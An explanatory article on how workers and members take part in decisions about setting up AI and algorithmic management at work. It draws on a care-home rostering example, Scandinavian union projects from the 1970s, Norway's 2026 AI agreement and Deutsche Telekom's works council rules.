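# Worker and member participation in deciding how AI is set up inside organisations

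## Decisions about AI at work and the ways people take part

Worker and member participation in AI decisions means that the people who work in an organisation, or who belong to it as members or volunteers, have a say in how it sets up the AI systems it uses. Participation can range from a notice to staff to a vote that binds management. Workers have contested the control of new machines since the first factories. AI adds software that does part of a manager's job by assigning, monitoring or evaluating work, either in place of a human manager or alongside one. This is usually called algorithmic management.

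The most common form of algorithmic management in Europe is shift scheduling. Software sets the shifts or rosters of 24% of workers in the European Union, and the tasks of 21%, according to the Joint Research Centre's *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025). The survey covered more than 70,000 workers in all 27 member states (European Commission, 2025). The figures include simple programs as well as AI in the strict sense, but an employer faces much the same choices with either.

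### Six decisions behind one roster

For example, the management of a care home may want software to draw up the monthly roster, which a senior nurse has always done by hand. Somebody then has to make at least six decisions, which together make up the system's configuration. American unions have already won contract clauses on most of them. The examples in the right-hand column come from *Take the Mic* (2025), a catalogue by TechEquity, an advocacy group that favours collective bargaining.

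| Decision | What the care home has to settle | A union contract clause on the same point |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption and purpose | Whether to buy the system at all, and whether it is there to save planning time, cut agency bills or reduce last-minute changes | The Central Ohio Transit Authority needs the union's consent before it introduces autonomous vehicles |
| Objective and trade-offs | What counts as a good roster, and how much a fairer one may cost | None listed |
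| Data and monitoring | Whether the system uses only contracts and leave requests, or also sick days and door-card times | A contract for Google Help workers at the contractor Accenture bans keystroke and mouse monitoring |
| Automation and override | Whether the software publishes the roster or only proposes one, and who may change it | Several contracts keep a human in the decision and let workers contest the result |
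| Rollout, training and job protection | Which ward goes first, who gets training, what happens to the nurse who used to plan | Las Vegas casino workers get severance pay if technology replaces them, and training for the jobs it creates |
| Review and withdrawal | Who checks the results, how often, and what would make the home switch the system off | The Google Help contract provides quarterly meetings with management about tools |

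The catalogue's bargaining examples include no clause that fixes what a system should optimise. The nearest thing is a Spanish agreement under which a food-delivery platform must tell unions who developed its algorithm and what data trained it. Yet the objective shapes everything a nurse sees on the roster. A scheduling program first rules out rosters that break the law or leave a ward without qualified staff. Many usually survive, and the program then picks the one with the lowest penalty, which in a simple version might look like this:

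penalty = a × wage cost + b × unfilled shifts + c × short rests + d × refused requests

The weights a, b, c and d set the trade-offs. If the vendor leaves c and d at zero, two rosters with equal cost and cover rank equally, even if one puts a nurse on an early shift straight after a late one. Most systems today include only the employer's criteria (cover, predicted demand, cost ceilings), according to *Algorithmic management isn’t the problem* (2025) by CEPS, a Brussels think tank. CEPS adds that nothing technical stops an employer from including rest periods, weekly hour bands or preferred co-workers. People can have a view on how large c should be without being able to read code.

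Decisions about how data is used can make workers object to tools they would otherwise welcome. Kochan, Armstrong and colleagues (2023), in *Bringing Worker Voice Into Generative AI*, describe a study of call-centre workers who approved of AI tools that helped them serve customers, but objected when management used such tools to monitor and control their time. The degree of automation also matters. Mariscal De Gante Martin and Villani (2026), in *Algorithmic management and working conditions in Europe*, found that software that directs how people carry out tasks, and at what pace, has the strongest links to lost discretion and more intense work. Those links vary considerably between countries, so the institutions around the software probably have some effect, though a survey of this kind cannot prove it. Even software meant to give staff more control can worry them. *Design and Appropriation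 of Computer-supported Self-scheduling Practices in Healthcare Shift Work* (2021) recounts earlier work on a self-scheduling algorithm, in which some healthcare workers feared losing influence over their hours.

An organisation settles these six matters over time. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) recommends an agreement that covers the whole life of a system. The employer would disclose the system's purpose and data sources before adopting it. Workers would test the system during rollout and could challenge unrealistic targets. Afterwards, both sides would track errors, workload and injuries, and check whether the employer had redeployed workers as promised.

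### Forms of participation, by power

In the weakest form of participation, the employer only informs workers. Spain's Riders Law, which *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) cites as a model, entitles worker representatives to learn the parameters and rules of algorithms that influence working conditions.

Consultation adds the right to give an opinion before the employer decides, but the employer still decides alone. The European Union's *Directive 2002/14/EC* (2002) makes both information and consultation minimum rights in firms with at least 50 employees or workplaces with at least 20, as each member state chooses. These rights cover decisions likely to substantially change how work is organised, which may well include introducing a new rostering system. Worker representatives can meet the employer and obtain a response with reasons, and the two sides must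 talk "with a view to reaching an agreement". If they don't reach one, the employer may still go ahead after listening and responding.

Co-determination removes that freedom on certain matters, where the employer may not act without the agreement of worker representatives or a ruling that replaces it. German law gives such rights to works councils, which are elected by all employees of a workplace and are separate from trade unions. Collective bargaining between an employer and a union ends in a binding contract, which can cover any subject the union is strong enough to insist on. The Writers Guild of America used it in 2023 to establish that studios cannot require writers to use AI. Few American workers have this option. TechEquity puts private-sector union membership at 5.9% in 2024. Ownership with a vote goes furthest. Workers in a cooperative own the firm and normally have one vote each,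 so on paper they can decide all six matters themselves or replace the managers who do.

The order is rough, since a works council that can block monitoring may have more power than a weak union whose contract covers little. An employer may also give staff a veto over data but only notify them about purpose, so whether they "have a say" depends on the decision. Proposals for reform tend to follow the same order. IPPR, a British think tank, wants a legal duty to disclose AI use, a duty to consult or even negotiate, new bargaining rights, and workers on boards.

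Co-design, or participatory design, is a method, so it has no place on this scale. Designers develop a system with the people who will use it or be affected by it, typically through interviews, workshops and prototype trials. A firm can run these workshops well and still ignore the results. *The Values of Value in AI Adoption* (2026), a study of user-experience designers, warns that such methods can become "participation washing" without the backing of a worker organisation or collective bargaining. Reviews of participatory AI projects also discuss this concern.

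The practice of ranking participation by power goes back to *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969). Sherry Arnstein arranged the kinds of participation she saw in American federal programmes for poor city districts on eight rungs. She called the bottom two, manipulation and therapy, "non-participation". She called the next three, informing, consultation and placation, tokenism, because people may speak but officials keep the right to decide. Only the top three, partnership, delegated power and citizen control, gave citizens real power. She argued that participation without a redistribution of power is an empty ritual that lets the powerful claim they considered all sides.

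One of Arnstein's own cases does not fit that verdict well. In Denver, planners assumed that residents who paid high prices at local shops needed consumer education. Residents explained that the shopkeepers also gave credit and were often the only people who would cash a welfare cheque. The planners dropped the education programme and agreed to set up credit institutions instead. Arnstein describes this as a result of consultation, a rung she counts as tokenism, where those in charge do not have to listen but sometimes do.

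### What participation might achieve

The Denver residents knew something the planners did not. More generally, the knowledge claim is that affected people have knowledge and interests that designers lack, so their input leads to better-aligned deployment. A deployment is better aligned when the system's objective and limits fit both those people's legitimate interests and the organisation's purpose.

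Shift scheduling provides a good argument for asking workers about specific cases as well as general principles. Uhde, Schlicker and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness and Decision-making in Collaborative Shift Scheduling Systems*, asked 51 healthcare workers, nearly all in Germany, what fairness means in a roster. Thirty-six mentioned equality, alone or together with need. The researchers then presented short stories in which two colleagues want the same day off, and asked how fair each decision was on a seven-point scale. Decisions that favoured the person with the greater need, such as an important doctor's appointment, scored 5.06 on average, against 4.57 for those that evened out free time and 4.11 for those that rewarded extra effort. Most scheduling algorithms implement some version of equality. A designer who had asked staff only the general question would have built in the same rule,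 although staff rated it less fair than deciding by need when they judged specific conflicts.

A need-based rule also requires facts that a database rarely holds and that nurses may not want to enter, such as who has a spouse to help with the children or why an appointment matters. Uhde and colleagues conclude that software should help staff settle such conflicts but leave the decision to them. Staff knowledge is therefore relevant to deciding how much to automate, as well as to choosing the objective.

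Managers' lack of knowledge and their conflicting interests need different remedies. If the care home's managers don't realise that their rosters ruin people's sleep, consultation may be enough. If they know this and still prefer the cheaper roster, they will learn nothing new from another meeting, and only a right to refuse the roster or a penalty for going ahead with it is likely to change their decision.

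The rival view, the consent claim, is that participation mainly produces legitimacy, the acceptance of a decision as rightly made, which can increase even if the decision is no better. Psychologists have long studied this effect as procedural justice, the fairness of the way a decision is made. *Feeling heard*, a paper on that experience, reports that subordinates who feel able to express their views and have them taken into account tend to be more engaged and satisfied at work, even when they do not influence the decision.

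Uhde and colleagues found something similar. Half of their participants read stories in which the system awarded the day off, and the other half read stories in which the two colleagues settled it together. The joint decisions scored 4.84 for fairness and the system's scored 4.33. Whether the participant got or lost the day off made no significant difference. The evidence is weak, because the paper reports the gap as significant at the 5% level, but its test statistic, F(1,49) = 3.31, corresponds to a p-value of about 0.075. The colleagues in the stories also really did decide, so the result does not show that a sham would work as well. Still, an employer who believes the consent claim could easily hold the workshop and leave the plan unchanged.

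Even supporters of participation promote it as a way to make workers more open to technology. The TUC, the British trade union federation, argues that Scandinavian workers are more open to using technology because they have more power over it.

### The case against

Some critics doubt that participation is worthwhile, even where it gives people power. Their simplest objection is that it causes delay. A person at a large AI firm told Kochan and colleagues that co-design takes time and "there's just no time", because the company wants to launch its products as soon as possible.

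Participants may also protect themselves at the expense of people who have no say. An expert in the same interviews described a colleague who had built a better tool for detecting breast cancer but could not get hospitals to adopt it. She did not understand why, because she saw it as an advantage that the tool might replace all the radiologists. The anecdote is second-hand, but if the tool was as good as she believed, the radiologists' influence harmed patients.

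Delegates may not speak for everyone either. Arnstein conceded that the powerless are not a uniform group and that it is hard to organise a representative, accountable body. The nurses' preference for need over equality also harms some staff. A young woman, one of three people Uhde and colleagues interviewed at length, recalled remarks that she could easily work 12 or 13 days in a row because she had no other obligations. A staff committee full of parents might build that assumption into the software.

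Workers may also lack the expertise to take part. TechEquity, which supports participation, admits that workers often lack the information to understand opaque systems and cannot take time off for consultations. Strong participation rights can even reduce the information available. *AI-Augmented Human Resource Management* (2026), based on interviews and group discussions about German companies, notes that a product's AI features may be played down to keep co-determination bodies from looking closely.

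Some broad evidence counts against the charge that participation causes delay. *From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) used a 2024 survey of about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries. Workers in occupations well suited to generative AI were more likely to use it, and this tendency was stronger where employees had a say in workplace decisions. Giving employees a say therefore does not seem to keep AI out. But the study measured use, and high use is equally consistent with the consent claim and the knowledge claim.

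### Three tests

One can tell the claims apart in a real case by asking whether the configuration changed, whether outcomes improved against a comparison, and whether acceptance rose even where nothing changed.

Evidence that participation changed an AI system's configuration has to identify a specific change, such as a different weight in the objective, a deleted data field, a new right to override the system, or a cancelled purchase. Minutes of well-attended meetings do not count. Even a specific change does not prove an improvement, as the radiologists' case suggests.

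The OECD's *The impact of AI on the workplace*, which reports surveys of employers and workers, found that consultation is associated with better outcomes for workers. Consultation may improve those outcomes, but it is equally possible that firms that treat people decently also tend to consult them. Comparison with a similar workplace without participation, or better still random assignment of who takes part, would help separate these explanations. The outcomes measured should also cover both sides of better alignment, which in the care home means the nurses' rest and hours as well as the residents' care and the budget.

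The acceptance test compares participants whose input changed nothing with those who got what they wanted. If both groups are equally satisfied, satisfaction is weak evidence of the system's quality.

The answers can overlap, since acceptance sometimes improves results by itself. Nurses interviewed by Uhde and colleagues described how staff rearranged a supposedly fixed roster among themselves until it suited them. A program's optimal schedule achieves little if half the ward swaps out of it, and staff who feel they had a part in it may leave it alone. Outcomes would then improve without any change to the formula, and anyone who had looked only at outcomes would wrongly attribute the improvement to the workers' knowledge rather than their consent.

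## Scandinavian unions and workplace computers from 1970

Unions were bargaining over software decades before the term "algorithmic management" came into use. In the late 1960s the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union, the largest union in Norway, asked the computer scientist Kristen Nygaard for help with the computers arriving in its members' factories. Nygaard had co-created Simula, a 1967 programming language that could model the queue in a shop or the best flow of goods through a warehouse. According to Hagen's *LO hadde en hånd på rattet da datamaskinene kom* (2026), he also saw that managers could misuse such systems to put pressure on job content, the pace of work and breaks.

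In 1970 the union decided to start its own research. Unions and employers had run joint projects for some time, but Nygaard and Bergo (1975) describe this in *The Trade Unions* as the first major research project in Norway that a union conducted without the employers.

### The metalworkers investigate their own factories

The original plan was conventional. Two researchers and two union staff members would study two or three computer systems for planning and controlling production, survey the union's goals, and turn those goals into demands. Local union branches at four workplaces would serve as reference groups.

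It didn't work, because the union's people could not apply the findings in the factories or in their union work. Ehn, in *Scandinavian Design*, blames the model that the project had copied. Consultants do this kind of research for managers, who have clear goals and have discussed for decades how to reach them. The unions had no settled goals for computer systems, so they had little use for reports on how to pursue them. The metalworkers first had to work out what they wanted from a system. This complicates the knowledge claim, which can easily imply that affected people already know what they want and only need to be asked.

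The project then reversed the roles, so that each branch chose problems that mattered at its own workplace and the researchers assisted. Union members formed investigation groups, which met for two to three hours at least twice a week and did homework in between, such as preparing proposals and discussing them with colleagues. The groups always started from a practical problem that every worker knew, and learned about planning and data processing as they tried to solve it. One group evaluated its company's planning systems, including an online production information system still under development. Others reviewed how workers had taken part in planning a new plant, proposed a reorganisation of a main assembly line, or drafted a policy programme for the branch. Stewart-Halevy, in *News from Nowhere*, traces participatory design back to work of this kind in Norwegian and Swedish metal factories.

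### The data agreements

Many of the shop stewards who had taken part wanted written guarantees at their own workplaces. The first local "data agreement" dates from early 1974, according to Ehn. Hilde Nagell of the Norwegian think tank Agenda, who has written a book on the country's computing pioneers, told Hagen that the project led to what was most likely the world's first such agreement, at the Viking-Askim factory. The metalworkers had already demanded a national agreement at the 1973 congress of LO, Norway's main union confederation. LO and the employers' confederation signed one in April 1975.

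The national agreement obliged management to inform employees about computer systems through their shop stewards, in a well-organised form and in language that non-specialists could understand. Management had to let the stewards give their views "as early as possible and before the management puts its decisions into effect". The stewards also had a right to all documentation on the hardware and software that the agreement covered. Unions could elect "data shop stewards", a new kind of representative with special responsibility for these systems. In a care home with rostering software, such a steward could have asked to see how the program weighs short rests against wage costs, and management would have had to explain it in terms a nurse could understand.

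The agreement was a form of consultation, with unusually strong rights to information and someone on the workers' side whose job was to use them. It did not give the union a veto, and a say before a decision takes effect may come late, since management could already have chosen the system. Many local agreements followed. According to Hagen, the early local agreements were forerunners of passages in Norway's Working Environment Act and in the Basic Agreement, the general contract between LO and the employers.

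### A locomotive repair shop in Örebro

DEMOS, a Swedish successor project, is a better example of what happened when workers objected to a particular system. It began in 1975 and involved unions at a newspaper, a metal factory, a department store and a State Railways repair shop in Örebro. Ehn, who worked on DEMOS, says openly that the researchers sided with the workers. His account is therefore partisan, though it includes the failures.

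In 1974 the railways told the union that they would introduce a planning system called ISA-KLAR. Management's project groups interviewed repair workers about their jobs, split each job into small steps, and combined the steps with a database of standard times from several large companies. The computer then produced work orders that specified the tools, the order of the steps and the time for each, down to crawling into position and removing a cotter pin. Much of today's algorithmic management in warehouses works similarly.

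Each project group included at least one union representative, so workers formally participated from the start. After two years the union was so dissatisfied with its lack of influence that it set up its own 14-member investigation group. At first it only wanted the DEMOS researchers to check the timings. After discussion, the union and the researchers agreed that it mattered more whether the system would take the skill out of the work, and the group moved on to the broader question of how the shop should plan production.

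The group found that the shop had other problems: work arrived unevenly, planning was poor, and people spent too much time searching for tools and spare parts. The union wanted management to fix these before anyone discussed measuring time by computer. Its representatives raised the demand in the project groups, but management and its consultants kept developing ISA-KLAR under cover of technical discussions, and how to plan the work never reached the agenda. Ehn calls the union's chances of influencing the design through those groups "more or less illusory".

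The local union then demanded a halt to the system until both sides had agreed on rules for its design and use, and the national union backed the demand. Management officially accepted and appointed new planning groups, each with two repair workers, a supervisor and a production technician. In practice, the repair workers did the design. They proposed that everyone should learn the whole repair cycle and that teams should plan their own work. A technical specialist checked the proposals and made only minor adjustments. In May 1978 the union also demanded a ban on measuring the work of individuals or groups, a right to approve design methods, and money for its own parallel investigations. It wanted management to count that money as part of the cost of any new system.

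Participation clearly affected how the system was set up, since the union got management to accept a halt and let workers draft an alternative. It is harder to tell whether the shop ran better as a result, partly because the DEMOS team did not evaluate the long-term effects. A 1988 report on the railways, which Ehn quotes, credits the union's perspective, the collective agreement and a real dialogue with management. But the shop also had a new managing director, whose ideas about efficient organisation largely overlapped with the union's.

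From January 1977, in the middle of the dispute, Sweden's Joint Regulation Act, often called the Codetermination Act, required employers to negotiate with the local union before major changes in production. The prime minister, Olof Palme, called it the greatest reform in Swedish society since universal suffrage. If the talks failed, the employer still decided alone, so despite its name the act mostly provided for consultation with a duty to negotiate. Ehn reports considerable disappointment among union members who had expected more.

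### UTOPIA: graphic workers design their own tools

By 1980 the researchers had concluded that unions' local influence was limited. A union could negotiate about training or the timing of a rollout, but the available technology often made it hard to create the kind of jobs its members wanted. *Designing Democracy* (Lundin, 2005) quotes a research programme from that year which describes existing production technology as an increasingly common and insurmountable barrier to union demands. The programme proposed an "offensive strategy" in which unions would develop alternative technology themselves.

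Many graphic workers had already lost their jobs to microelectronics, and in Britain and the United States the whole occupation was at risk. The Nordic Graphic Workers' Union initiated the UTOPIA project, which started in 1981, to design computer tools for newspaper page make-up and image processing. The name is a Scandinavian acronym for training, technology and products from a quality-of-work perspective. About fifteen people took part on average, and five of the participants were graphic workers. Most of the money came from the Swedish Centre for Working Life, a research institute funded by a wage tax on all employers, so employers indirectly paid for most of the union's project.

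The participants began by teaching each other. Graphic workers learned what computers could do, researchers learned how a page is put together, and both groups visited newspapers, laboratories and vendors. When the researchers then tried to describe the work with the usual diagrams of data and information flows, they had severe difficulty communicating with the graphic workers.

The design work went much better once the project started building mock-ups. *Co-operative Design*, a retrospective from 2000 by Bødker, Ehn and colleagues, lists wooden mice, a cardboard laser printer and paper menus. Colour slides showed what would appear on the screen at each step. The graphic workers made up pages on this simulated equipment and developed their requirements from what they found they needed. The project also had a box of waxed cards that people could rearrange to try out different ways of organising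 work. Much of a craft is tacit, meaning that skilled people can do it but struggle to put it into words, and a mock-up lets them show it. The nurses who judged specific roster conflicts differently from how they judged fairness in general are a similar case.

In 1983 the project published requirement specifications, which set out what workers should demand of new technology and work organisation. Unions used them in collective bargaining and local negotiations. Liber, a state-owned Swedish publisher and computer supplier, was developing a text and image system. The project wrote requirements for this system and studied a pilot of the image system in production at the newspaper Aftonbladet. About 50,000 union members received the final issue of the project newsletter.

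The research programme was meant to give unions sole responsibility for developing the alternatives, but they depended on a manufacturer to build the system and on a newspaper to try it. Both were about as friendly as a union could hope for, since the manufacturer was state-owned and the newspaper was Social Democratic. Even so, the researchers themselves spoke of a "single demonstration example". Bødker and colleagues consider the experience and methods that came out of the project more important than the pilot tool.

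Lundin also cites an observer who noted in 1990 that Swedish graphic workers had kept their occupations to a considerably greater extent than those in English-speaking countries. This is weak evidence that UTOPIA helped, because Swedish unions had more power in general and might have protected these jobs without the project.

### What workers changed and what they didn't

Across these projects, workers gained most in getting information and in influencing how management introduced systems. In Örebro they also contested the purpose of a system, but only after they had left management's project groups and demanded a halt. They had the least influence on whether management adopted a system and on what suppliers built. UTOPIA was an attempt to give them more influence on what suppliers built, and it got as far as a specification and a pilot.

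Bødker and colleagues, who took part, are more critical. Looking back at the early 1980s, they write that management opposed the union's suggested changes in work, while the union opposed management's suggested technology. Production did not change, so productivity did not improve. The unions learned a great deal about technology and contributed to important laws and agreements, but the work "did not really become more 'rewarding'".

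The retrospective notes the irony that by 2000 the unions were weaker, yet production had changed in the direction that unions and workers had wanted in the early 1980s. Productivity had increased, work had become more rewarding, and top management strongly supported the change. The retrospective leaves the cause open. One plausible explanation is that the workers' ideas spread once managers expected to profit from them. That would support the knowledge claim, because the ideas turned out to be good for firms as well as workers. It would also mean that bargaining rights did not get the ideas adopted. But this explanation only covers proposals that can benefit both sides, such as giving skilled people more responsibility. It is of little help in understanding decisions where one side gains at the other's expense, which may include measuring how long each worker takes to remove a bolt.

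One Swedish union confederation, TCO, did influence suppliers through the market, by certifying computer equipment and especially display screens. TCO represented 1.3 million white-collar employees. By 2000 more than 100 million people worldwide used equipment with its label, according to Bødker and colleagues, and most of them did not know that a union was behind it. Support from user organisations helped make the label a selling point. However, labels work best for things a laboratory can test, and it would be much harder to certify that a scheduling program makes fair trade-offs.

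### Why the workshops outlasted the bargaining power

According to Ehn, participatory design promises to give workers more control over their workplace, which management tends to find controversial, and to produce better systems because skilled users help design them. A company can easily want better systems without giving up any control.

In the late 1960s, Swedish unions and employers ran joint experiments with group work and richer jobs, which were supposed to give job satisfaction and productivity equal weight. In practice, management mostly wanted to solve its recruitment and absenteeism problems, while the unions wanted influence. The employers' confederation set up its own projects and in 1975 launched a "new factory" programme, which gave shop-floor groups more independence but left the hierarchy above them unchanged. Ehn argues that this strengthened management's overall control.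 Nygaard's and Ehn's projects were partly a reaction to this, but something similar later happened to their own methods.

The methods were easy to reuse elsewhere. In the following years researchers used mock-ups and prototypes with Danish companies such as Bang & Olufsen, and with schoolchildren designing storytelling machines. Design teams could not bring the workers' bargaining power to each new project, because it depended on strong unions, public money and sympathetic governments. By 2000 many employers were also buying standard software that they could only adapt, which often left less to design locally.

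The researchers changed as well. Bødker and colleagues write that their early work centred on struggle, negotiations, vetoes, laws and agreements, and was weak on design methods. They say they have since "become more of designers than of politicians". In a later project with the Danish labour inspection service, they worked with both managers and ordinary staff and sometimes paid too little attention to the relationships between them. They conclude that it is easy to be "seduced by a friendly atmosphere until the real power issues show up". *Bargaining and Participation in Norway* describes a similar drift in formal rights, with the participation laws and institutions of the 1970s remaining in place while their aim moved from democracy for its own sake towards productivity.

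### Norway's AI agreement of October 2026

AI has renewed interest in the older tradition. In *Participatory AI*, Elmqvist, Hoggan and Schulz (2025) draw on participatory design to propose a Scandinavian approach to AI, with a framework for more democratic and people-centred adoption at work. Employers are free to ignore such a framework, whereas the 1975 agreement bound them. Nagell thinks that Norwegian unions have forgotten the clear conditions they once set for new technology.

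Two months after Hagen published her criticism, the Norwegian government signed an agreement on AI at work with four national organisations representing employees (LO, Unio, Akademikerne and YS) and four representing employers (NHO, KS, Virke and Spekter). It is the first joint national agreement of its kind in the Nordic countries, according to Bevanger (2026), in *Tripartite “superpower” to help roll out AI in Norwegian working life*. Sweden, Denmark and Finland have no similar plans so far and rely on existing laws, collective agreements and the EU's AI Act.

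The agreement runs from 2 October 2026 to the end of 2029. According to Xinhua's *Norway reaches agreement with labor, employer groups on workplace AI use* (2026), the parties will cooperate on productivity, skills, preventing exclusion and harm to working conditions, and sharing experience of responsible AI use. A coordination group will follow up the agreement. Digi.no's *Ny arbeidslivsavtale om KI* (2026) reports that the group includes the parties, state agencies and research groups that know about AI and working life. The digitalisation ministry provides the group's secretariat.

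The agreement still leaves open most of what would matter to an individual workplace. It is a letter of intent, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Regjeringen og arbeidslivet inngår KI-avtale*, published before the signing. Under it, employers should introduce AI in line with the Working Environment Act and existing participation arrangements, so their binding duties are the ones they already had. When Håbrekke (2026), in *Spillereglene i norsk arbeidsliv må gjelde for tek-gigantene òg*, asked how the agreement would protect the most exposed occupations, LO's deputy leader Henriette Jevnaker answered that it was too early to name concrete measures. She said the agreement's purpose was to ensure nobody sets other laws aside in favour of AI.

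That could still be useful, because the existing duties do not seem to work very well for AI. In a June 2026 survey by Akademikerne, one in four people with higher education said that union representatives were not involved when their workplace introduced AI. Cox and Oosterwijk (2024), in *Algorithmic Management in the Workplace*, studied seven sectors in Norway, Sweden and Finland and found that decisions about introducing algorithmic tools often left too little room for participation and negotiation. They drew on interviews with trade unionists and union-affiliated workers, who may be more critical than average.

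Norway's offshore safety regulator, Havtil, has less reason to take the unions' side. It asked employers' organisations and unions in its industry what they were doing to strengthen participation in AI, including when and how workers should take part. Only three replied, according to its *Sikkerhetsforum arbeidstakermedvirkning* (2026). Havtil concluded in March that only limited work was being done to put the participation requirements into practice, and its inspections had found no clear improvement across the industry.

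## Deutsche Telekom and the German works council veto

A German employer often needs the works council's agreement before introducing a new computer system, while a Norwegian employer may go ahead after informing the shop stewards and listening to them. Deutsche Telekom, the former state telephone company, has turned the works council's right to withhold agreement into a routine procedure for checking AI systems.

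### How the veto works

The right comes from section 87(1) no. 6 of the Works Constitution Act, which covers the introduction and use of technical systems intended to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. Courts read this broadly, although the wording seems to fit time clocks and cameras better than office software. Since 1975 the Federal Labour Court has asked whether a system can monitor people, regardless of whether the employer wants to use it that way. *KI in der Arbeitswelt* (2025), a guide from the textile employers' association Südwesttextil, accepts that even a theoretical possibility of monitoring is enough. AI systems therefore regularly need the works council's agreement.

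A good argument for the broad reading is that an employer's intentions are hard to prove and can change after the purchase. A care home might buy rostering software to save planning time and notice a year later that the logs show which nurses refuse extra shifts. If the right depended on the original purpose, the works council would have had no say when the home chose the software, and it might never learn that the purpose had changed.

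A commercial care home in Germany would follow roughly this procedure. While management is still planning, it has to tell the works council what the software does, what it is for and how it will affect staff, and discuss those effects. At this stage the works council has only a right to be consulted. But because the software records who swaps or refuses shifts, management also needs the council's agreement before using it. The two sides would normally negotiate a works agreement that settles, for example, who may open the logs and why.

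If management and the works council can't agree, either side can call in a conciliation board, which has equal numbers of members from each side and an impartial chair who can break a tie. The board's decision is binding and replaces the missing agreement. Management can't proceed alone, and a guide for employers by the CHRO Association, an organisation of senior personnel managers, describes co-determination as a veto right. But the board may approve a system that the works council opposes, so the veto is better understood as a power to delay a system and attach conditions to it.

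If an employer skips the procedure, the works council can ask a labour court to stop a rollout or suspend a system already in use, according to Covington's *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026), a law firm's overview for employers. A court may also find that employees did not have to follow instructions based on the system. French law, by comparison, gives employee representatives only a right to consultation on new technology.

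Since 2021, the law has also presumed that a works council needs an outside expert when it has to assess an AI system, and the employer pays for the expert. Without an expert, a nurse on the works council would probably have to rely on the vendor's account of what the software records.

### What the veto does not cover

In 2024 a labour court in Hamburg rejected a works council's claim to co-determination over an employer's decision to let staff use ChatGPT in a web browser through private accounts. The employer had no access to the accounts and so could not use them to monitor anyone.

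This is logical, since the right protects employees against monitoring, but it could reward careless employers. A firm that buys a company licence, with central accounts and security settings, will probably need the works council's agreement, while one that leaves staff to use their private accounts may not. The DGB (2026), Germany's main union confederation, already lists unofficial "shadow AI" as an unsolved problem of AI at work, along with liability for data protection breaches.

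Works councils have no veto over data protection as such. Simmons & Simmons' *No Enforceable Co-Determination Right in Data Protection Law* (2025) describes a dispute over a new personnel management system. A conciliation board had imposed an agreement that covered the software's functions and when the employer could use log data to monitor staff. The works council went to court because it considered the data protection rules inadequate, particularly for employee data processed in the United States. In December 2024 the Hesse Regional Labour Court upheld the board's decision. It held that the board may rule only on matters where the works council has an enforceable right, and that data protection is not one of them. The works council may still demand information and check whether the employer obeys the law. Other regional courts may decide differently.

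In the care home, this means the works council could stop managers from using the logs to judge individual nurses, but it probably couldn't force the home to keep those logs on a European server.

The works council's power therefore varies across the six decisions. Haipeter, Wannöffel and colleagues (2024) point out in *Human-centered AI through employee participation* that works councils also have co-determination rights over the distribution of working hours, which matters a great deal for a rostering program. The table combines this right with those in Covington's overview.

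| Decision | What the works council of a German care home can do |
|---|---|
| Adoption and purpose | Demand information and consultation during planning; withhold agreement if the software can monitor staff |
| Objective and trade-offs | Insist on agreement where the objective determines working hours |
| Data and monitoring | Insist on agreement about monitoring, but not about data protection as such |
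| Automation and override | Insist on agreement about AI-based criteria for assessing staff or selecting them for dismissal |
| Rollout, training and job protection | Take part in decisions on training; in a major reorganisation, force a compensation plan but not a change of course |
| Review and withdrawal | Demand information throughout; ask a court to suspend software introduced without the required agreement |

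A works council that thinks the home doesn't need the software has no direct right to stop the purchase. But nearly all software keeps logs that could be used to monitor staff, so the council can often withhold its agreement on monitoring until it gets something else, such as better training. This kind of bargaining has limits. Haipeter and colleagues cite research on wearable devices and digital assistants in logistics and manufacturing, where works councils negotiated restrictions on using data to control performance and in return accepted that the technology would save labour.

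### Telekom's rules for every new system

Deutsche Telekom both develops AI tools and uses them on its own staff. In 2022 it had more than 90,000 employees in Germany, and the German state still held nearly 32% of its shares. Nearly 80% of the workforce belongs to a union, which is very high for a technology company. Many IT systems run across the whole group, so a 27-member group works council negotiates about them. The council has an IT committee whose members know the subject.

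The group works council used to negotiate a separate agreement for each new digital tool. It found this too slow, especially once AI was developing quickly. In March 2021 it reached a new framework agreement with management on planning, introducing and changing IT systems. In October 2022 the two sides added an "AI Manifesto", which, despite its name, is a company agreement.

The manifesto bans the use of AI to monitor employees' performance or behaviour, or to analyse and influence their emotions or mental state. Software that scores how friendly a call-centre agent sounds would presumably break that rule. Only people may draw conclusions that have legal or similarly serious effects on an employee, and employees indirectly affected by a machine's conclusion can request a review. Telekom may use biometric data only where a separate company agreement allows it. It must also tell employees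 when they are interacting with a learning machine.

Depending on the risk, the manifesto also requires management to tell the group works council early on where a system's data comes from, how it will check the model's quality in operation, and what it will do in an emergency. A joint expert group of works council members and managers sees the results of training and tests and helps to develop the risk assessments. If there are signs that Telekom is using a system in breach of the manifesto, works councils can demand an unscheduled check.

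Each new system goes through a process called the digital roadmap. Management informs the group works council as early as possible, and the works council helps draw up a "system profile", which is the basis for a review. The system's risk level determines what happens next.

| Level | What the system could do | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Little or no harm to employees | The existing IT agreement is enough |
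| 2 | Reduce employees' freedom to decide, for example through a digital twin (a computer model of a real object or process) | Management has to be transparent and assess the risks; the parties usually renegotiate parts of the IT agreement |
| 3 and 4 | Detect and process employees' behaviour, for example with sensors | Approval before use, or a ban if necessary |
| 5 | Monitor behaviour or performance, with consequences for pay | The works council rejects the system, but can partly agree later if a review rules the monitoring out |

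The exception at level 5 lets Telekom keep a useful system if it can remove the function that employees object to. For example, it might buy software that routes customer calls but switch off its ranking of agents. In the 1970s, the Swedish railway workers had to demand a halt to the whole planning system before management would discuss such questions.

Negotiations are faster because the general rules always apply. The group works council and management no longer argue about whether the works council has a right to be involved, and negotiate only about systems that need to deviate from those rules. Haipeter and colleagues call company agreements of this kind "agile". Management also benefits because it can introduce harmless systems more quickly.

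The procedure also covers jobs to some extent. Management has to present its digitalisation goals before the system arrives, so the works council can ask about possible job losses at that stage. This is useful because it is hard to see afterwards which tasks AI has taken over, as the software keeps assigning everyone a full day's work.

### What the Telekom case proves

The manifesto certainly changed the rules for configuring AI at Telekom, but it is less clear how much it changed particular systems. Haipeter and colleagues don't name any tool that the works council stopped or that lost a function. Works council members told the researchers that they had rarely needed the veto, and that when they did, it was often because of a misunderstanding.

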